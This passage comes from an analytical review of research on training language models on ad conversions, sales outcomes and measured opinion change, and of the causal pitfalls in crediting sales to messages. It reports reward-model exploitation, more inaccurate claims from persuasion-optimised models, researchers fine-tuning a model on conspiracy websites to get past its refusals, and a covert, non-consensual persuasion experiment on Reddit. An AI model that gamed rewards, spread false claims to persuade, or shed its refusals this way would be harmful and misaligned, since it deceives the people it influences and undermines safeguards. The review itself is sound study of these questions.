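For each search, the model writes five ads. The algorithm scores each ad against the group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every word in an ad receives the ad's score, because nobody can tell which word would have produced the sale. RELATE applies some penalties only to the words responsible, such as blacklisted terms and overused phrases. Wang and colleagues call this credit assignment. It makes training more precise about the rules but doesn't identify which words persuade.

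They added the rewards one at a time to see what each contributed. The scores below come from step 150 of training, and all are automatic, not reactions from real customers.

| Rewards in use | Predicted click-and-conversion rate (%) | Diversity | Correctness, relevance and low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + predicted conversions | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
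| + diversity | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + correctness, relevance and risk | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| + credit to individual words (full RELATE) | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding predicted conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the ads became more repetitive and less accurate. Adding the other rewards fixed these problems but removed most of the predicted gain. Exaggerated ads may really sell better, in which case the other rewards reduced sales for Baidu's advertisers. Or the predictor may have overrated such ads, as reward models tend to do when they are heavily exploited, and the extra sales would never have happened. Only a live test of the model without the other rewards could settle this, and Wang and colleagues put only the complete system online.

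In that live test, RELATE's rate of clicks with conversions was 9.19 per cent higher than that of Baidu's older ad-writing model. The test measured real conversions, although the training had used predicted ones. A newer model trained by imitation, with filters to remove bad ads, had already gained 5.25 per cent over the same older model. RELATE's advantage over the imitation model is therefore about 3.7 per cent, which is the better estimate of what reinforcement learning added. Wang and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant but give no margin of error. Baidu's automatic compliance screening approved 94 per cent of RELATE's ads, compared with 83 per cent of the imitation model's.

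### Training on recorded purchases

Some developers have trained on recorded conversions, but the clearest example doesn't write messages. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, describes a system that ranks potential customers for the sales staff of a carmaker, who can follow up only the most promising ones. Each month the system ranks the leads, waits 30 days to see who converts, and updates itself on the results. Around 1.5 per cent convert. A lead that doesn't convert earns a reward of zero, and one that does earns

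1 / log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days taken / 30)

The reward is 0.5 for a customer ranked first who converts on day 15, and about 0.05 for one ranked thousandth who converts on the same day. Over 160 days in two provincial markets, with 16.5 million leads and 280 salespeople, conversions were 4.7 per cent higher in one market (p = 0.047) and 8.7 per cent higher in the other (p = 0.002).

This shows that a model can improve using real purchases, even when they are rare and come a month late, at least when it chooses whom to contact. But the reward is flawed because sales staff put more effort into highly ranked customers, which makes those customers more likely to buy, and the system then gets credit for ranking them highly. Zhang acknowledges that conversion records mix the customer's intentions with the salesperson's effort.

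*Learning to Sell* (2026) avoids such problems by using a simulated market instead of real customers. In it, a 30-billion-parameter model learned to bargain with buyers over several items, with a reward based on the surplus it won and on keeping to the rules. The simulation can compute this reward exactly and restart as often as needed. Training raised the model's average reward from −0.329 to 0.407. GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting averaged 0.309, closing more deals but accepting worse offers. These results don't establish that the model can persuade real shoppers.

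Javo, a sales chatbot for websites, is the closest example of a message writer trained on real sales. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), written by the chief executive of the company that makes Javo, reports training it on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The company first trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate the seller's side. It then used DPO on 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, meaning a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Only 17.4 per cent of the conversations in the collection had a recorded outcome.

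Javo therefore learned partly from real outcomes and partly from customers' statements that they meant to buy. The pairs also didn't come from randomized tests. A customer who has already decided to buy will move toward a purchase after almost any reply, so matching replies by their point in the conversation removes only some of the difference between customers.

The systems differ in where their training scores came from and in what their live tests measured.

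| System | What it produces | Source of the training score | What the live test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama (Meta) | Ad text | Predicted clicks | Clicks |
| Baidu's headline writer | Feed headlines | Predicted clicks, plus quality and diversity checks | Clicks and reading time |
| CTOP (Alibaba) | Product titles | Measured clicks | Clicks and revenue per thousand views |
| RELATE (Baidu) | Search ads | Predicted clicks with conversions, plus quality and diversity checks | Real clicks with conversions |
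| Javo | Sales chat | Recorded bookings and leads, and stated intentions to buy | Revenue and conversions |
| SalesLoop | A ranking of customers | Recorded conversions | Conversions |
| *Learning to Sell* | Bargaining offers | Results in a simulated market | No live test |

In a test from May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an identical chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to no chatbot or, on 20 of the sites, to human staff. According to Tannenbaum, revenue per visitor was 10 per cent higher with Javo than with no chatbot. Among visitors who chatted, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6 per cent higher than GPT-5.2's. It was about the same as the human staff's (11.26 per cent for Javo and 11.20 per cent for staff), but a conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for staff. Customers returned about as many goods with Javo as they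 did without a chatbot.

The figures are hard to reconcile. Tannenbaum also reports that revenue per visitor was 16.9 per cent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. If it was 10 per cent higher with Javo than with no chatbot, then it was about 6 per cent lower with GPT-5.2 than with no chatbot. That is possible, since a poor assistant can put customers off, but Tannenbaum doesn't discuss it. Only about 8 per cent of visitors chatted, and everyone else had the same experience with either chatbot. For a 21.6 per cent advantage among chatters to raise total revenue by 16.9 per cent, chatters would have to bring in nearly four fifths of all revenue, unless Javo also sold them much larger orders.

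Tannenbaum says the study had no independent statistical review and was not registered in advance. Its comparison with GPT-5.2 would be the most direct evidence so far that training on real sales conversations makes a model sell more, but it is weak evidence until someone outside the company explains or replicates the numbers. Even if the result holds up, much of the gain may come from the imitation stage. In a benchmark with simulated customers, the original model scored 5.73 out of 10, the version trained only by imitation scored 6.51, and the finished Javo scored 7.01.

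## Have language models been trained on measured opinion change?

Language models have so far been only partly trained on measured opinion change. Researchers have trained a reward model on people's measured opinion changes and used its predictions to choose what a chatbot says next, and one small experiment adjusted a model's parameters using stored before-and-after ratings. As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have used reinforcement learning to update a model on the opinion changes of real people it was talking to. Most of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published.

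### How the study measured a change of mind

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments in which UK adults chatted with one of 19 language models. The model argued for one of 707 policy positions, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Before the chat, each participant answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the scale of the second answer and averaged the three. Participants answered the same questions again after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average.

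People's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the chat, such as having thought about the issue for longer. A control group therefore answered the same questions before and after a chat about something neutral, such as dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final answers, adjusted for their starting answers. The three experiments produced 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

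Random assignment makes this a good measure of a model's average effect. But training requires a score for each conversation, and nobody can observe what a participant would have answered without the chat, so the researchers had to estimate it.

### Copying good conversations and choosing good replies

The first experiment supplied the data for two training methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples. To choose the examples, the researchers excluded all conversations with six small models that had persuaded people less than a single written message from GPT-4o did. They predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from the issue and the participant's starting opinion, age, politics and other characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded this prediction by the most, and trained on 9,270 of them.

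Taking the top quarter of conversations is a noisy way to find good ones. The standard errors in the study's supplement imply that people's final answers typically differ by about 15 points from what their starting answers predict, while the gap between the most and least persuasive versions of the same model, described below, was only about three points. Many conversations probably reached the top quarter because of who the participant was, or by chance, rather than because the model argued well.

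The other method used a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, including the unsuccessful ones. They cut each conversation off after every exchange, so that the model learned to predict the final persuasive result from any point. To keep it from learning accidental patterns in the opinion data, they also had it predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how the participant would rate the conversation.

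The reward model was then used during live conversations. After each message from a participant, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

Best-of-k selection, like ad testing, doesn't change the model that writes the text. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't use the reward model to update the chatbot by reinforcement learning, whereas Meta did update AdLlama this way.

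Selection can only pick from what the chatbot already tends to write. A reply it would produce once in a thousand attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among 12 candidates, whereas reinforcement learning could make such a reply common. Selection also takes more compute in use, because the chatbot must write 12 replies for every one it sends. However, it is less prone to reward hacking, since every candidate is something the chatbot would plausibly have written anyway.

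### What each method added

The second experiment tested both methods, separately and together, on a small and a large version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The table shows the effects on opinion in percentage points compared with the control group, with people who left after the chat counted as not having changed their minds.

| Model | Neither method | Copying only | Reward model only | Both |
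|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.72 | 6.47 | 8.57 | 8.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.42 | 7.56 | 9.45 | 9.60 |

Among people who stayed, the reward model added 2.32 points on average to a baseline of 7.3, an increase of nearly a third. Copying, which uses only the successful conversations, added 0.26 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). As with Alibaba's product titles, the reward model may have done better because it also learned from failures.

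The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and more persuasive than the large Llama without either method. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model chose the small Llama's replies. The experiment doesn't show that a small reward model would choose as well.

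It is also unclear how accurately the reward model predicted any one person's opinion, because the supplement's description of its training gives no figure. The evidence that it learned something useful is indirect. People who read the replies it chose changed their opinions more, on average, than people who read the chatbot's ordinary replies. This could have happened even if its predictions for individuals were poor, because it only had to rank replies to the same person slightly better than chance, many times over. AdLlama's reward model was useful even though it did only slightly better than guessing.

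For models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8 (p = 0.003). The gain was zero in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. If that is right, choosing among replies helps least with the models that are already most persuasive, and changing the models themselves might achieve more.

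The design further restricted the reward model's choice by randomly assigning each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting facts. All the candidates followed that strategy, so the reward model couldn't switch from stories to facts when a story wasn't working. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound on what a reward model can do.

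Outcome data made models more persuasive, but so did other methods, and it wasn't clearly the best of them. A one-paragraph instruction to lead with new facts and evidence made models 2.29 points more persuasive than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible, which is about the same as the reward model's gain on the open models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version because of training that OpenAI has not described in detail. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

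### Why persuasion came with more false claims

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. To test the method, they had two professional fact-checkers rate a sample of 198 messages, and these ratings agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

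In the open models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Copying increased that share by 4.89 points but didn't make the models more persuasive. On average, conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points and contained about six checkable claims, 16 per cent of which were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, they moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained about 22 checkable claims, 30 per cent of which were inaccurate.

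Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the models persuade by making many claims and become less accurate as they make more. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more opinion change. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government institute behind much of the research, suggests that models eventually run out of facts they know reliably and fall back on weaker material. An alternative explanation is that false claims persuade better, so any model rewarded for persuasion learns to make them.

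Two results support the by-product explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told the large Llama to invent evidence whenever that might work better than the truth. It made more inaccurate claims than a version told to use facts but was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.157).

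The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An increase that small could hardly have changed opinions much, even if each false claim were very effective. The test makes it unlikely that permission to lie gives a model a large advantage, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive a model would be if it lied often and skilfully.

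The number of claims also can't easily explain the whole gain from the reward model. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. It must also have scored replies higher for qualities other than the number of claims, such as relevance to the participant's last message.

Later work by much of the same team also suggests that volume matters. In one 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to replies of about 50 words, written at the speed of a human debater. The AI had been 4.1 points more persuasive than coached elite debaters, but these limits removed its entire advantage. A model trained on opinion change would therefore probably learn to write long, dense replies.

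### Changing the model itself

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came closer to training a text-writing model on opinion change. They started with the small Llama 3.1 model and Anthropic's published data on how people's agreement with a claim changed after reading an argument for it. The model refused instructions to be more persuasive, even in a version altered to refuse less, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied.

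They then trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's data, whether or not those arguments had changed anyone's mind. Only the last stage used opinion change. For each claim, they paired arguments whose effects on agreement differed by more than two points on the rating scale, and trained the model to prefer the one that had moved agreement further. They did this with identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, the method Alibaba used for its titles.

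The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues from one of these models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Imitation made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than conspiracy training alone (p = 0.006). Training on opinion change added another 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence that opinion change makes a poor reward. With about 175 people in each group, the true gain from the last stage could have been as large as about 0.2 standard deviations. The step size in that stage was at least ten times smaller than in the imitation stage, so the model may have barely changed. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text, even with persuasive instructions and personal information about each reader. That conflicts with the larger studies and suggests that the test may have missed real effects. Dalmiere and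 colleagues didn't preregister their analysis.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) both use reinforcement learning to train persuaders on belief change, but the listeners are language models. The section on simulated people covers whether such listeners can replace real ones.

People have tried to learn from measured opinion change too. In the 2026 experiments, 43 elite debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them their earlier conversations, how far each one had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation but became only 1.0 point more persuasive (plausible range −0.5 to 2.5). Each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, too few to give more than a noisy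 signal, while a model can pool the results of tens of thousands.

### Deltas on Reddit

People also record changes of opinion outside experiments. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, they post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". A public collection of the forum's discussions from before 2016 contains 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). A delta resembles a ready-made training reward because it comes from the person whose opinion changed and costs the trainer nothing.

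Deltas are a coarse measure of opinion change. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that posters award them for abandoning a view, for qualifying it, or just for conceding a good point, and that the yes-or-no award probably misses smaller shifts. The posters have also chosen to invite disagreement, so arguments that work on them may not work on people who haven't asked to be persuaded.

Some posters give deltas more readily than others, so comparing replies from different discussions would reward arguments for having an easier audience. The collection reduces this problem by pairing each reply that won a delta with one that didn't, from the same discussion and on a similar subject. It has 4,263 pairs, far fewer than Meta had for AdLlama.

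Winning replies are hard to tell from losing ones. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a test in which a language model read single exchanges from these pairs and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view. When the instructions explained how deltas work, the model correctly identified 43 to 46 per cent of the winning replies and 62 to 64 per cent of the losing ones, or about 54 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A general-purpose model's judgement is therefore a poor substitute for the deltas, though a model trained on them might do better.

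### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich researchers ran their covert experiment on ChangeMyView and used deltas to measure persuasion. According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, one model wrote 16 replies, another judged them in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner. This was also best-of-k selection, but a judge model picked the reply instead of a reward model trained on outcomes.

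The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| The same, plus the poster's inferred personal traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% | 2–3% |

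Only the fine-tuned model had learned from deltas, and it did about half as well as the models that had not. It was meant to match the community's style, so it may have learned to write like an ordinary forum member, which may have worked less well than the general-purpose models' own style. The other two groups used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o, so the training was not the only difference. Still, the result fits the weak effect of copying in the *Levers* study.

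The gap between the AI replies and the human comments is less reliable than it looks in the table. The human figure covers all direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. The researchers also excluded posts that people later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If posters whose views had changed were more or less likely than others to delete their posts, the exclusion would distort the AI's success rate.

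The experiment was unethical because the posters had not agreed to take part and thought they were arguing with other people. For the personalised replies, a model read up to 100 of the poster's past contributions to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, but the researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment was over. In the *Levers* study, by contrast, participants signed a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI, and a debrief afterwards explained that it had tried to persuade them.

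Anyone can train a model on old deltas without deceiving new people, but those deltas show only which human comments earned them. To learn from reactions to its own arguments, a model would have to post them. If the posters knew an AI had written the arguments, they might award deltas differently, and the model would be learning to persuade wary people.

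## Can an outcome be credited to the message?

The effect of a message is the difference between what a person did after receiving it and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe both. *Advertising Measurement* (2026), teaching slides by a marketing professor at the University of California, San Diego, describes this as a missing-data problem that models can only partly make up for.

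A shop that rewards a model for every sale therefore rewards it for many sales it didn't cause. This does less damage than it might seem to, because training only requires knowing whether a message did better than others the model might have sent, not how much it achieved. If the model chooses between messages at random, the sales that would have happened anyway cancel out.

### How the cancelling works

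Much of the reinforcement learning of language models rests on a formula called the policy gradient. Let x be what the model knows about the person and the situation, m the message, R the outcome, and π(m | x) the probability that the model writes m in situation x. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Then

∇(average R) = average of [R × ∇ log π(m | x)]

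In words, each message becomes more likely in proportion to the outcome that followed it. Now split the outcome into two parts:

R = b + d(m)

Here b is what this person would have done without any message, and d(m) is what message m added. If the model draws m at random, b is the same whichever message it draws. Averaged over all the messages it might have drawn, b contributes

b × Σ π(m | x) ∇ log π(m | x) = b × Σ ∇π(m | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

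The first step works because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Suppose a model sends ad A to 80 per cent of people and ad B to 20 per cent, and a single parameter sets the balance. With the usual way of turning a parameter into a probability, each sale after A pushes the parameter 0.2 units towards A, and each sale after B pushes it 0.8 units towards B. Of 100 people who would buy whatever they saw, about 80 see A and 20 see B, so their purchases push the parameter about 16 units each way and cancel out. If the 100 people would buy only after seeing B, just the 16-unit push towards B remains, and the model learns to send B more often.

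The cancelling is exact only on average. By chance, 85 of the 100 might see A, and the balance would then shift even if both messages worked equally well. Trainers can reduce this noise by subtracting a prediction of b from each outcome. Even a poor prediction leaves the average update unchanged, as long as it doesn't depend on the message. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) builds a learning algorithm on the same split and lets b change over time, so a shop's Christmas rush need not mislead training if all its ads run throughout the rush. *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles* (2022) notes that the best action depends only on the part of the reward that differs between actions.

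This kind of training finds the best message among those the model might send, but it can't show whether that message is better than sending nothing. If every version of a shop's pop-up chat annoys customers, the model will learn to send the least annoying one. To find out whether the model should send anything, the shop has to send nothing to some randomly chosen customers and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

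### When the cancelling fails

The argument holds only if the choice of message is random given x, the trainer knows the probabilities, and one person's message does not affect another person's outcome.

In stored records of human persuaders, the messages usually weren't chosen at random. For example, a salesperson might offer discounts only to customers who sound hesitant. Discounts will then tend to come before lost sales in the transcripts, and a model trained on them will learn to withhold discounts. The salesperson was reacting to tone of voice, which the transcripts don't record, so b differs between the customers who heard about the discount and those who didn't.

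The probabilities matter because they set the size of each push. In the example above, a sale after A counted for 0.2 only because the trainer knew that A went to 80 per cent of people. A language model can calculate the probability of any text it wrote. But if an advertiser picks one of five suggested texts and a platform then decides who sees it, the probability that a given person sees a given text also depends on choices that nobody recorded. To learn from another writer's messages, a trainer has to multiply each outcome by the new model's probability of writing the message divided by the old writer's, which is unknown for human salespeople. Systems that log their own choices are easier to learn from. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used causal inference to predict the effects of changing the system that placed ads on Microsoft's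 Bing.

People influence one another, which makes comparisons between messages less reliable. If a customer who saw ad B recommends the product to a friend who saw ad A, the friend's purchase is credited to A. Researchers can't test for every form of this influence. It is probably small for most online ads, but harder to dismiss for political arguments, which people repeat to one another. *Advertising Measurement* suggests assigning messages to whole groups instead of individuals, which leaves the trainer with fewer independent results.

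### Ads that reach different audiences

On advertising platforms, the main threat to randomness is the delivery system, which shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond. Suppose a platform shows two ads, A and B, to 10,000 people each. B is better than A by one percentage point among both keen buyers and indifferent people, but the platform sends A mostly to the keen buyers and B mostly to the indifferent people.

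| | Keen buyers | Indifferent people | Overall purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 8,000 see it, 10% buy (800) | 2,000 see it, 1% buy (20) | 8.2% |
| Ad B | 2,000 see it, 11% buy (220) | 8,000 see it, 2% buy (160) | 3.8% |

Ad A is worse than ad B but seems to sell more than twice as well. If each ad had reached equal numbers of both groups, A would have scored 5.5 per cent and B 6.5 per cent. Showing the ads to a million people wouldn't help, because the error comes from who saw each ad, not from chance. A trainer who knew which people were keen could compare the ads within each group and see that B sells better in both. Without that information, a reward model trained on this pair would learn to score A's wording higher. AdLlama's matched pairs reduce this risk but don't remove it.

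Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found this kind of sorting in a 2018 Facebook experiment they ran to help the City of Detroit recruit staff. The ads targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Over three weeks, Facebook showed 14 ads a total of 533,161 times to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2 per cent of the audience for the domestic violence unit officer ads and 47.4 per cent for the patrol officer ads. Even the two public service announcements used as controls reached different audiences, 57.0 and 50.8 per cent female.

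A five-point gap between men and women is unlikely to reverse a result on its own. But gender was one of the few characteristics that Facebook reported, and its delivery system uses far more information. Braun and Schwartz also argue that reversals are more likely during a test than in ordinary advertising, where the platform can stop showing a weak ad. During a test it has to keep showing the weak ad, so it picks the people most likely to respond, who may be better customers whichever ad they see.

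The most extensive evidence comes from Meta. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examines 181,890 A/B tests run by Meta's advertisers. For each test, it compares the audiences on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a person for ad targeting. In 22 per cent of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, at least part-time, so they had little reason to exaggerate. They stress that Meta intends the sorting, because an advertiser choosing between two campaigns wants to know how each will perform with normal delivery.

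That is a reasonable goal for an advertiser, but a training reward built on it would mix two skills. A model could raise its score by writing more persuasively, or by using words that lead the delivery system to show the ad to people who are keener to buy. In the example, A's advantage comes entirely from the second skill.

Advertisers can limit the sorting. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on the comments beneath social media ads, gave each version the same budget, launched them all at once, tried to show each person only one ad, and told the platform to maximize reach instead of engagement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance among tests in which every setting that could steer delivery was identical. Only three of the 181,890 tests met that standard, and a search of two years of tests found 17 more. Comparing wording without interference from the sorting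 is therefore possible, but a platform's existing records will not supply the millions of such comparisons a developer might want.

### Comparing with people who saw no ad

Meta's lift tests compare showing an ad with not showing it. The platform randomly divides the advertiser's audience into a test group and a control group, and runs its usual auction for each advertising slot in both. When the ad wins a slot in the control group, the platform shows the runner-up instead. Both groups go through the same selection, so any difference in their purchases comes from the ad. Across 3,204 lift tests, Burtch and colleagues found differences between the groups above 0.2 standard deviations in only 0.16 per cent of comparisons.

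Lift tests don't fully solve the problem of comparing two ads. Giving each ad its own control group accounts for differences in what the two audiences would have bought anyway, but not for differences in how strongly they respond to ads. If keen buyers respond more to any ad, the ad that reaches more of them will still look better.

Many advertisers estimate an ad's effect without an experiment, by adjusting ordinary records for differences between the people who saw the ad and those who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well this works on 663 Facebook experiments, which typically lasted 30 days and covered about seven million people. They set the control groups aside, estimated each ad's effect from the remaining records, and compared the estimates with the experimental results. They could adjust for more than 5,000 characteristics of each person,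 including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond.

The matching method estimates each person's probability of seeing the ad and compares people with similar probabilities. Double machine learning also predicts who will buy and combines the two predictions. The table gives the median lift, meaning the percentage increase in the rate at which people took the action.

| Action after the ad | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
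|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times the true median. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error to missing data. Whether somebody sees an ad depends on details of each auction that platforms don't normally keep, so even a very good model lacks the information it needs.

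The methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. A trainer could still use the estimates to rank messages if all were too high by the same proportion. Because the errors were uneven, a model trained on the estimates would tend to copy whatever advertisers write to their existing customers.

Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, explain how small differences between audiences can distort an ad's measured effect. In an example based on 19 retail experiments at Yahoo, customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, and a successful ad adds 35 cents. If the people who saw the ad would have spent $1 more than other people without it, the ad will appear to have added $1.35, almost four times its true effect.

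### Last-click attribution

Businesses often use a simpler rule, last-click attribution, which gives all the credit for a purchase to the last ad the buyer clicked. Lewis and colleagues identify two mistakes in this rule. It assumes that an ad nobody clicked had no effect, although online ads can lead people to buy in physical shops. It also assumes that the clicked ad caused the purchase, which is especially doubtful for search ads, because they appear to people who are already looking for the product. Somebody who searches for "ebay shoes" will probably buy shoes on eBay with or without an ad.

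Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested whether search ads caused the sales credited to them. In large field experiments, eBay switched off its search ads in a random sample of US cities. Ads shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Without the ads, people clicked the unpaid link to eBay instead, so sales credited to ads fell but actual sales did not. Across eBay's search advertising, the true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested.

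The result doesn't apply to every company. A later study of Bing, described in *Advertising Measurement*, found that when rivals advertise on searches for a company's name, the company's own ads keep visitors who would otherwise go elsewhere. Last-click attribution would credit eBay's ads and these defensive ads in the same way, although only the defensive ads changed what people did.

Randomisation doesn't fix last-click attribution. Suppose a shop shows two ads to separate random groups of 10,000 people, and 100 people in each group would buy regardless of the ad. The first ad describes the shop's range, and 20 of the 100 buyers click it. The second has a button marked "Continue to checkout", and 80 of the 100 click it. Each group makes 100 purchases, but last-click attribution credits 20 to the first ad and 80 to the second. The people who would have bought anyway no longer cancel out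 when the ads are compared, because the ad affects whether their purchases are counted. A model trained on this reward would learn to get clicks from people who were already going to buy.

Credit for sales has already gone to the wrong party without any AI training. *Advertising Measurement* reports that Honey, a PayPal-owned browser extension with 17 million members, took influencers' commissions by replacing the codes that credit them for sales with its own.

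The remedy is to count purchases by everyone randomly assigned a message, whether or not they clicked. Meta's lift tests do this, but its A/B tests report only purchases that Meta attributes to an ad. OpenAI's automatic bidding and Baidu's RELATE rely on purchases that follow a click, so RELATE's gain may include some customers who would have reached the same shop another way.

More elaborate attribution rules divide the credit among all the ads a buyer saw. They still tend to leave out people who didn't buy, and they credit the whole sale to marketing.

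### Which reply earned the sale?

The same question arises within a single conversation. Suppose a customer has a 10 per cent chance of buying when a chat starts and a 30 per cent chance after the chatbot's third reply. The fourth reply is pushy and lowers the chance to 15 per cent, but the chatbot recovers and makes the sale after ten replies. If the trainer scores only the whole conversation, the pushy reply gets as much credit as the good one before it.

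Rewarding all ten replies in a conversation according to whether it ends in a sale does not bias training. The chatbot draws each reply at random given the conversation so far, so the policy gradient applies to each reply separately. If pushy replies put customers off, they will turn up more often in failed sales over enough conversations. Training is slower, however, because the effect of each reply is hard to separate from the effects of the other nine and the customer's own intentions.

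The alternative is to credit each reply with the change it makes to the predicted outcome. In the example, the fourth reply would get −15 points, and the ten credits would add up to 90, the rise from a 10 per cent chance of a sale at the start to a certain sale. The idea goes back to work on temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. *TRACE* (2026) points out that these methods often need additional resources, such as a second model to make the predictions, labels for each step, or many simulated continuations of the same conversation.

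The exact way to judge a reply is to return to the same point in the conversation and try a different reply. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, notes that the number of conversations needed grows exponentially with conversation length. Trying two replies at each of ten turns would take 1,024 conversations, but a real customer can have only one of them.

When the customer is simulated, the trainer can instead measure how its attitude changes after each message. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a persuader that practises on another language model. After each exchange, the training program copies the conversation, asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before, and discards the copy. Each answer is scored as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and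 the persuader's reward for that reply is half the change in the average score. The persuader attempts each scenario four times, and the listener's initial attitude is the same each time, so it doesn't affect the comparison between attempts.

Persuaders trained this way won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained only on outcomes. For every persuader, at least 15 per cent of replies made the listener less receptive, and a single score for the whole conversation would have rewarded those replies whenever the conversation ended well. The researchers also kept a reward for the final decision, because a model rewarded only for progress could keep making the listener more receptive without asking for a commitment.

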